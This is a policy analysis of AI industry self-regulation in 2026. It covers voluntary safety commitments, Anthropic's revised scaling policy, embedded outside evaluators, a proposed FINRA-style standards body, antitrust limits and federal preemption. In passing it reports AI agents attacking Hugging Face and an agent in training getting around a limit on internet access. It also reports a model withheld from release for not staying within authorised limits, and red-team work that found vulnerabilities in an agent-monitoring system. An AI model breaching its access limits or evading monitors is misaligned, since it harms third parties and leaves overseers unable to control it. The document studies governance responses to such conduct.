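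The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else, a gap of about ten of the 30 points. Membership itself earned a company at least one point, for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but one point accounts for little of the gap. Selection is a better explanation, because the Forum admits only developers that already publish safety guidelines, and the commitments suit such companies better than they suit Adobe or Salesforce. Inflection, the one early signatory outside the Forum, scored only 37%, but Microsoft had hired most of Inflection's staff in early 2024.

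A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept the commitment. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so some may have kept others without announcing it. The scoring could also be generous. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

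The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI, for example, was already red-teaming GPT-4 before it promised the White House that it would red-team its models. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway.

### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

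It is much easier to check whether a company has published a document. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the non-profit evaluator METR, included at least ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories by March 2025, just after the deadline: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, counts 12 companies with such frameworks by 2026. One of them, Magic, was not an original signatory, so about five of the original 16 had probably still not published one.

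Two of the ten would have had a framework without Seoul. Anthropic published one in September 2023. In a progress report released just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) dates its framework to December 2023. Several of the other frameworks appeared shortly before the Paris summit, which suggests that a public deadline with a simple test gets companies to act.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model above its threshold is far harder to check. An outsider would have to know how dangerous the model was, how well the safeguards worked, and whether the company had moved the threshold.

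### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on what they do, whether or not they promised to do it. In July 2026, a panel of experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports top scores of 2.66 for Anthropic (a C+), 2.28 for OpenAI and 2.01 for Google DeepMind (both a C). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute notes that Mistral came last although it is the leading AI company in the region with the strictest AI law.

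The grades were highest for information sharing, where the best company got a B+ and none failed. They were lowest for existential safety, which concerns AI that could threaten humanity as a whole. The best grade there was a D+, and six of the nine companies failed. Existential safety is also an unsolved research problem, which makes it harder than publishing information.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its choice of indicators reflects its concern with large-scale risks, and a reader who worries more about discrimination or jobs might weight the areas differently. The ranking is harder to attribute to that concern, because Wang and colleagues also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three, using another rubric and mostly different questions.

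The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All four companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's retreat attracted the most attention because its pledge had been the clearest. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they would require. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

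PC Gamer reported that version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now opens with recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's own duties include a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports, with rules for outside review.

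Anthropic mainly argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors moved ahead. The public may end up less safe if a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead. Anthropic (2026) also said that more than two years of experience had shown the policy's shortcomings, and that the new version would make the company's decisions more transparent. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

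Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters only when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and many people had understood the policy as a way for the company to keep itself from giving in to competitive pressure. Firstpost said the change weakened a cornerstone of the company's safety promises.

The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic agreed, with no exception for a close race, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its thresholds. If Anthropic argues that it sets the thresholds itself, then the promise never constrained it much. California's SB 53 wouldn't prevent such a withdrawal either, as long as the company explained it.

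Anthropic's argument is strongest against a long pause by one company. It also supports a joint agreement, since companies that would each stop if the others did could promise to stop together. The Frontier Model Forum includes six such companies, but nothing it has published commits its members to a common pause. Antitrust law may be one reason, since a pact among competitors to delay products would invite a lawsuit. Another may be that a pact without Chinese developers or xAI would leave much of the problem unsolved.

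Anthropic has so far carried out the part of the new policy that is easiest to verify. It published risk reports in February and August, and METR reviewed sections of both. For one review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An outside reviewer can therefore say whether the company's reasoning is sound but can't make the company stop.

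### Pauses and a shelved release

Developers stopped some of their work several times in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. In September, OpenAI stopped more of its work after an agent in training got around a limit on internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

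OpenAI probably took the costliest step of any developer when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The company withheld it because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The delay could lose OpenAI customers, so it is better evidence of restraint than any published framework.

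None of these accounts describes the Frontier Model Forum or any other shared body as taking part in the decisions. Each company was responding to incidents involving its own systems. The Forum's members could have warned one another privately under their information-sharing agreement, but nobody has said that they did. The outsiders with a visible role were the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which investigated the Hugging Face attack.

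The pauses complicate Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge, since both companies stopped some work without waiting for competitors. But the pauses lasted only weeks, and an agent that breaks into other people's computers not only endangers the public but also exposes its developer to lawsuits. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company might act differently if a pause had no end date and the danger fell mainly on the public.

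### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could make promises like these easier to check. When Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September to give evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, Amodei wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

Negotiations went less smoothly. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, cites two people familiar with the talks who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. The companies feared that evaluators would pass trade secrets to competitors. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The fear is reasonable, but details of how a company trains its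 model can be trade secrets and also the best clue to why the model misbehaves.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some confidential details. The third adds employee-level access, and METR is the only evaluator known to have it. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

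OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on staff interviews, conflicts of interest and publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms, and the evaluators published their own accounts.

| Evaluator | Host | Task | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Six staff with access close to that of the company's own risk assessors | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
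| SecureBio | Anthropic | Review of the biological and chemical chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | Model tests and adversarial testing, at an early stage | More limited rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Six people for four months, looking for models that covertly resist control | OpenAI may redact confidential details, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
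| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one large training run | OpenAI's general protocol |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests | Nothing on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI gives its evaluators much less access than an employee has. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to interview staff. Apollo's team can freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. Apollo can publish important information from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or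 Apollo can establish it independently.

OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may publicly explain the limits on its work, a useful protection because readers will at least learn where it could not look. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wanted evaluators to give it time to fix problems before publishing them. That is normal practice for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it makes less sense for a finding that the company broke a promise.

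Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the programme more broadly, because OpenAI decides much of what evaluators may examine. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. According to the article, the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. Better access would not have solved that problem without more time and people.

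### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Both companies choose their own evaluators, but the evaluators are funded differently. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models, and its donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have signed an open letter against such commercial ties. An evaluator that also sells a developer's products has an obvious reason to judge that developer leniently.

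Employees may also be reluctant to talk to evaluators. Weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements, it fired three employees, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a copy of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this. Whichever account is right, the firings may discourage other employees from telling evaluators about problems.

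Outside researchers have found faults when companies let them test their systems. According to METR's list of its work, a METR researcher and a Redwood Research colleague spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also found new weaknesses. Both companies agreed to these tests voluntarily, and the published summaries gave outsiders information they could not have got from a safety framework.

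No shared body set the terms for embedded evaluators. METR proposed some in October, including private staff interviews and prompt publication. But each company negotiated separately, and OpenAI gave different terms to each of its four evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, which had already published a report on outside assessors, could have agreed minimum terms for all its members. Common terms would have made it harder for a company to offer less and would have spared small non-profits from bargaining alone with some of the richest companies in the world.

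As thezvi points out, none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, although this was a main purpose of the September pledge. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closer because it lets METR publish findings about the company's practices without a veto, so METR may be able to tell the public if Anthropic breaks a safety promise. At OpenAI, disclosure would still depend on the company itself, a regulator or an employee willing to take the risk.

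## The plan for an industry self-regulator in the United States

While Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating separately with their outside evaluators, they and Google were also planning a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could set common terms. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies modeled it on FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulator, but under the current plan it would not answer to a federal agency as FINRA does.

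### From federal oversight to none

The idea gained support after the government showed that it could cut off access to a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. A company that can suddenly be forced to withdraw its main product may well prefer a strict review with known rules.

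All three companies published proposals for federal rules that month. According to Tech Policy Press, Google proposed a regulatory organisation that industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. On 14 July Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It proposed a standards body under federal oversight that would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model scoring above its thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

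The developers would help write the first tests. Hassabis wanted the body to eventually replace these with secret tests of its own, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer. He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the proposal within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had argued in June for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with legal power to block unsafe models. The rivals' plans differ on whether a private or public body would make the first decision, though Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called them remarkably similar. The aviation model is also partly private, because the agency lets manufacturers' employees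 do much of the certification work. That practice drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

For a while, the government seemed likely to provide the oversight. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a self-regulatory body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. But a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then decided to go ahead on their own. They had been discussing a standards body since before Amodei's September essay (The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*).

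OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on the idea, and later that month they hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It was probably still a plan at the beginning of December, when Ramzanali and Lenhart listed a self-regulator modelled on FINRA among the ideas policymakers and pundits had suggested. Much was still undecided in the September reports, including what the Authority could do to a company that broke its rules, who would fund it, whether Meta would join, and how the Authority would treat open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

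The companies first asked for a federal supervisor, but the administration couldn't agree on one. Their request counts somewhat against the view that they wanted the Authority in order to avoid regulation. But without a supervisor, the Authority doesn't solve the problem they had in June, because the Commerce Department could still impose export controls on a model that the Authority had approved. The Authority would be more useful to them in Congress, where the new Democratic majority arrives in January 2027, about when they hoped to launch it. Legislators might decide that a law was less urgent if the Authority was already testing models.

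### How FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires firms that trade securities for the public to join it, so a firm it expels can no longer trade for the public. It now oversees more than 3,200 firms and 630,000 people.

The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment before it approves or rejects them. Thomas (2026) points out in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organisation it supervises. Public governors outnumber industry governors 12 to 10 on FINRA's board, and a public governor may not have a material business relationship with a member firm.

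If FINRA's staff accuse a brokerage firm of misleading customers, a panel hears the case, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The panel can fine, suspend or expel the firm, which can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million.

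The courts have insisted on SEC oversight. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A private body without a supervisor could not hold that kind of power over companies that had never agreed to its rules.

The New York Stock Exchange policed its own members without a federal supervisor until Congress created the SEC in 1934. The exchange's president at the time, Richard Whitney, opposed the new law. Four years later he went to prison for embezzlement, including from the exchange's fund for the families of dead members.

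In the securities industry, even supervised self-regulation came to need more government involvement. According to a Cato Institute analysis, experience exposed gaps in the work of the stock exchanges and FINRA's predecessor, and Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC more power to change their rules, write its own and enforce the law directly. An AI body might follow the same path, which would reassure people who see the Authority as a first step and worry those who want to keep government out. But the SEC already supervised the securities bodies when Congress expanded its powers, and the Authority would start without a federal supervisor.

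FINRA's critics already think it is too gentle. Ramzanali and Lenhart quote Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, who considers self-regulation at most "a small part of a broader regulatory framework". They also quote Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial rules and found "little evidence" that FINRA can adequately police brokers. Better Markets expects an AI version without an agency behind it to be even weaker.

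For example, when FINRA proposed tighter supervision of brokers with bad records, Better Markets objected that the rules only made it "a little bit costlier" for firms to hire them (InvestmentNews' *Better Markets blasts Finra's proposal to strengthen supervision of high-risk brokers*). An association of lawyers who represent investors supported the rules as progress. In March 2026, though, investor advocates told a House subcommittee that FINRA was drifting towards an "industry-first" posture, according to Financial Advisor's *Critics Slam Finra's Industry Tilt At House Hearing* (2026).

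FINRA's response to a review of its enforcement programme, published three months later, will not have reassured them. FINRA (2026) wrote that effective self-regulation emphasises education and outreach to deal with risks before discipline becomes necessary, though it promised to pursue violations vigorously where appropriate. Early warnings can prevent harm, but they can also be an excuse for not punishing anyone. Because every broker has to belong to FINRA, there are no similar firms outside it to compare against, so we can't tell from such a comparison whether the public would do better without it.

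### What the Authority would lack

The table compares FINRA with the body Hassabis proposed in July and the one the three companies were planning in September.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for brokers serving the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Undecided; no law compels anyone to join |
| Supervisor | SEC | A federal agency, not named | None |
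| Rules | Take effect under SEC oversight | The body writes tests and works with federal agencies | The body sets its own standards |
| Board | Majority of public governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Undecided |
| Funding | Mainly fees from member firms | Mostly industry | Undecided |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Eventually, no American release without a pass | Undecided |
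| Appeal | SEC, then federal courts | Not described | Undecided |

The companies could fill some of these gaps themselves by giving outsiders most of the seats on the board, as FINRA does, and signing a contract that lets the Authority fine them. But a contract binds only those who sign it. Unlike a broker in FINRA, a member facing an expensive ruling could leave and keep selling its models.

Without a supervisor, the Authority would also have less reason to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that a self-regulator's easiest course is to write one set of rules that meets its obligations and then stop. He would therefore let a federal agency demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Companies would usually rather write the rule than have officials write it. Nobody could put that pressure on the Authority, except perhaps a Congress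 close to passing a law.

Thomas expects self-regulators to enforce their rules partly because members want someone to check their rivals. Each rule burdens some developers more than others, so at least one company usually gains when the body enforces it. This is plausible if a neutral staff decides the cases. But in a body run by three developers, a company that asks for an investigation this year may face one next year, so all three have a reason not to ask for investigations.

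Funding would also test how serious the companies are. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, so fifty would cost the Authority $50 million before it paid for any computing. That is more than 16 times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in its second year. If three developers split the bill, each could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. Thomas would instead fund the Authority through a levy on companies that sell computing power, though only a legislature could impose one. Those companies would pass the cost on to all their customers.

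Congress has also set up supervised private regulators for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, according to Thomas, although Fortune describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The horse racing body answers to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Congress could therefore choose a supervisor with more relevant expertise than the SEC. Thomas favours one built around CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, because the SEC can't judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon.

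### Antitrust limits on safety coordination

Federal supervision also protects a self-regulator from antitrust lawsuits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When FINRA bars a broker from the market, it acts under a federal law and the SEC can reverse its decision. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly shut a rival out of a market without similar federal supervision, they would not have this defence.

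The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). The exchange had told its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because no federal agency had the power to review what the exchange had done.

Competitors have also misused bodies that write safety standards. In 1980, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes in its electrical code, which many state and local governments adopted as law. The proposal lost by 394 to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and the Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that the private code's influence on legislation did not make the steel companies immune from antitrust liability.

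Antitrust law still allows the Authority to do a good deal. It could publish a test for dangerous biological knowledge that any developer may use or ignore, and members could warn each other about stolen weights. The antitrust risk grows as members give up more of their freedom to compete. A deal on common limits like those OpenAI proposed in November (do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*) would be especially risky, because competitors would agree to hold back their products.

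A good motive might not protect it from an antitrust challenge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety and left that question to Congress. A limit on AI training is a different kind of restriction, and a judge might be more sympathetic after the incidents of 2026, but company lawyers probably won't want to rely on that.

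Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination. In the meantime, he suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act, which lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with some antitrust protection. This would again involve the government, because the attorney general would first have to find, after consulting the FTC's chairman, that no agreement less harmful to competition would serve the purpose.

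The case against an exception is that it would protect the behaviour that smaller companies fear. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times. A general exception for anything the members called safety would allow them to do what Gomez alleges. A narrow exception could meet much of this objection by covering only agency-approved tests, warnings and pauses, and leaving prices, customers and access to computing under ordinary law.

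### Who would count as a frontier developer

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made a broader charge of regulatory capture, accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to win rules that would damage start-ups. Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported exempting smaller developers from California's SB 53. For that law the reply was a good one, because the state legislature, not Anthropic, sets the law's revenue threshold.

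The charge is harder to answer for the Authority, because it might decide whom its own rules cover. Under Hassabis's proposal, it would choose and update the benchmarks that define a frontier model. He promises to exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the frontier. But a small company with a new training method that needs little computing power could cross a benchmark threshold while it still had few staff and little revenue. A threshold based on computing power would miss that company, even if its model was dangerous. Benchmarks are therefore probably better for finding dangerous models, but also more likely to bring a new competitor under the rules.

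Thomas would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the figure California uses, and let the federal supervisor update it. He would not leave this to the self-regulator, because established companies have an interest in choosing a threshold that suits them. He would also have members elect the industry's board seats together, so that no company is guaranteed one, and require new independent governors to win majorities among both the industry and the independent members. These safeguards answer Sacks fairly well, but most of them need a statute.

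Meta's Mark Zuckerberg objects to the whole approach and reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart. A slower release process would delay Meta while it tries to catch up, and the open-weight models it has released fit badly into a system built around checks by the developer. These interests don't make Zuckerberg wrong, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have interests too. But if Meta stays out, the Authority can't claim to represent the American industry.

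Hassabis would have developers work with the body to fix critical weaknesses found after release, which would be harder for open-weight developers. OpenAI can change a model that runs on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies. Reviewers might therefore demand a much wider safety margin from open models, or effectively ban the most capable ones. A stricter test can be justified if the harm can't be undone, but whether it is fair depends on who sets it, and the three companies behind the Authority earn most of their AI revenue from models they keep closed.

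Hassabis offers open-source representatives seats on the board. Thomas proposes a public register of approved open-weight models, tested at public expense so that small companies using them don't each have to pay for their own tests. But he would not give the companies that deploy those models a vote in the self-regulator. The supervising agency would set their rules, and he may see this as protecting them from their competitors.

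Enforcement is also uncertain for foreign models. Hassabis wants his standards to cover every frontier model sold in America, but TechCentral notes that he doesn't explain how to make Chinese developers submit to testing. Thomas would forbid American cloud companies from hosting uncertified foreign models. The Authority could not order that, and if Google and its partners agreed to refuse such models, a foreign developer or its American customers could accuse them of an illegal boycott.

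### Licensed verifiers instead of one self-regulator

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose whether to seek certification and from whom. Each body would regularly audit the developers it certified and could withdraw their certificates, and the government could withdraw the body's licence.

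In return, a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers caused by misusing its models. Suppose a criminal uses a chatbot to help him break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The developer's certificate would defeat the claim, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball hoped that this protection would lead companies to accept oversight voluntarily, and that private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could.

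Competition between verifiers could improve the standards, or it could produce the cheap, undemanding audits that Charlie Bullock expects under Anthropic's draft bill. Before 2008, banks similarly wanted high credit ratings for their mortgage securities and paid the agencies that gave them. Ball answers that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier that ignores violations. But officials would have to discover those violations, which requires some of the expertise they hoped to leave to the verifiers. Victims such as the hospital also can no longer recover their costs from the developer.

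State Senator Jerry McNerney brought a similar idea to California's legislature in 2025. His bill, SB 813, would have had the state designate private organisations to certify AI models, and an early version gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage. Under a second bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and people could report auditors' misconduct to it. This bill gives developers no legal protection, but enrolment alone doesn't test whether an auditor is competent.

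Ramzanali and Lenhart reported in December 2026 that California would soon begin designating and overseeing independent organisations that verify AI risks. If the Authority also certifies auditors, its certification could compete with the state's designation. A developer might prefer auditors approved by its own industry, but it would need state-approved ones wherever state approval carried legal weight.

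### The FRONTIER Act and its preemption clause

The main federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. Depending on their size, frontier developers would have to undergo independent audits, publish information about their models, write risk-management frameworks and report incidents, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

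Section 9(b) of the original bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, though states could keep rules protecting minors. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaced this bar with floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)). The full revised text was still not public ten days later.

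Suppose the federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident and a state gave them three. The original clause could override the state's deadline, leaving developers with 15 days everywhere. The new clause would preserve the three-day deadline, which a developer might in practice follow nationwide. Trade associations want to avoid this outcome. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued at a panel on 1 December for a harmonised national approach and warned that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

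The two positions differ mainly in what happens if the federal law is weak, since a strong enough law would leave states little to add. States could strengthen a weak law that set only a floor, but Congress would have to act again if the law preempted stricter state rules. Utah's experience suggests that state legislators can face pressure from Washington even without preemption. In February 2026 the White House called Representative Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate after passing a House committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

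The FRONTIER Act could also give the Authority the power it now lacks. If the law required audits and let regulators decide who was competent to perform them, they would likely turn to the Authority's list of certified auditors. Regulators could then end up relying on a body that three of the audited companies had founded. Certifying auditors is therefore probably the Authority's best chance of shaping regulation, and the part of the plan that most needs an independent board.

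### The White House accord and the FTC

Meanwhile, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review compliance. The accord isn't legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding.

Administration officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each also "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January. The deadline for hiring auditors is a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would presumably apply. Without common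 standards, the six auditors could approve quite different controls.

The accord goes further than the companies' own plan in two ways. It includes Meta and Nvidia, which the Authority has not brought in, and the government helped set its deadlines. But it has no equivalent of the SEC. If a company's auditor finds a serious problem, the published milestones don't specify who has to act on it.

The FTC might provide some enforcement, because it can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that falsely tells customers it complies with the accord could be making a deceptive claim. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe how the FTC took on internet privacy this way from the mid-1990s, without a general privacy law. It often held companies to their own published privacy policies then.

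Facebook's case shows how slowly this can work. The FTC accused the company of breaking its privacy promises and settled in 2012 with an order. Facebook paid a penalty only after violating that order, when it was fined $5 billion in 2019. The agency generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind, so a developer that broke the accord might at first receive only an order to stop misleading people. A developer could also protect itself by promising very little. For example, a company that says it will "aim to" hold a meeting hasn't deceived anyone if the meeting never takes place.

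## What shared bodies do to public and official opinion

A promise to "aim to" hold a meeting may be too vague for the FTC to enforce but still persuade a voter or legislator that a law isn't needed yet. In the forestalling model, this belief decides the outcome, because people campaign for a law only if they think it would add enough to what companies already do. The best evidence on whether voluntary programmes create that belief comes from experiments about the environment, not AI.

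### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on three groups that press for environmental rules: voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes, in which companies limited their own environmental harm, made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. Audubon, an American bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists, and the study of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, which surveys people in American local government.

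In a 2019 article for his business school, Stanford GSB, Malhotra gives the stock market's circuit breakers as an example of forestalling. They halt trading when prices fall sharply and may head off a new tax.

The result for activists matters most to whether a voluntary programme can forestall a law. If a modest programme satisfies even people who care enough to join a campaign group, the campaign for a law may never start. The result for officials is harder to apply to AI, because local officials don't write AI statutes and members of Congress hear from lobbyists on both sides about what a voluntary programme is worth.

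Because full participation matters, the Frontier Model Forum probably affects opinion less than its members might hope, since xAI and the Chinese developers don't belong to it. The White House accord comes closer to covering the American industry, so it may do more to reduce demand for a law. California's SB 53 fits this pattern, since the legislature cited gaps in some developers' reporting as part of its case for the law.

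### Promises that people believe

Voters usually can't check what a company has done, so their demand for a law depends on what they think it has done. *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) expresses this as R = R(P(L), M(L)), where R is the public's demand for one more government rule and L is how much people think companies already do voluntarily. R rises with P, the good people expect the rule to do, and falls with M, the cost they expect if companies have to do more. When L rises, demand for the rule falls both because less of the problem seems to be left, which lowers P, and because further improvements look more expensive, which raises M.

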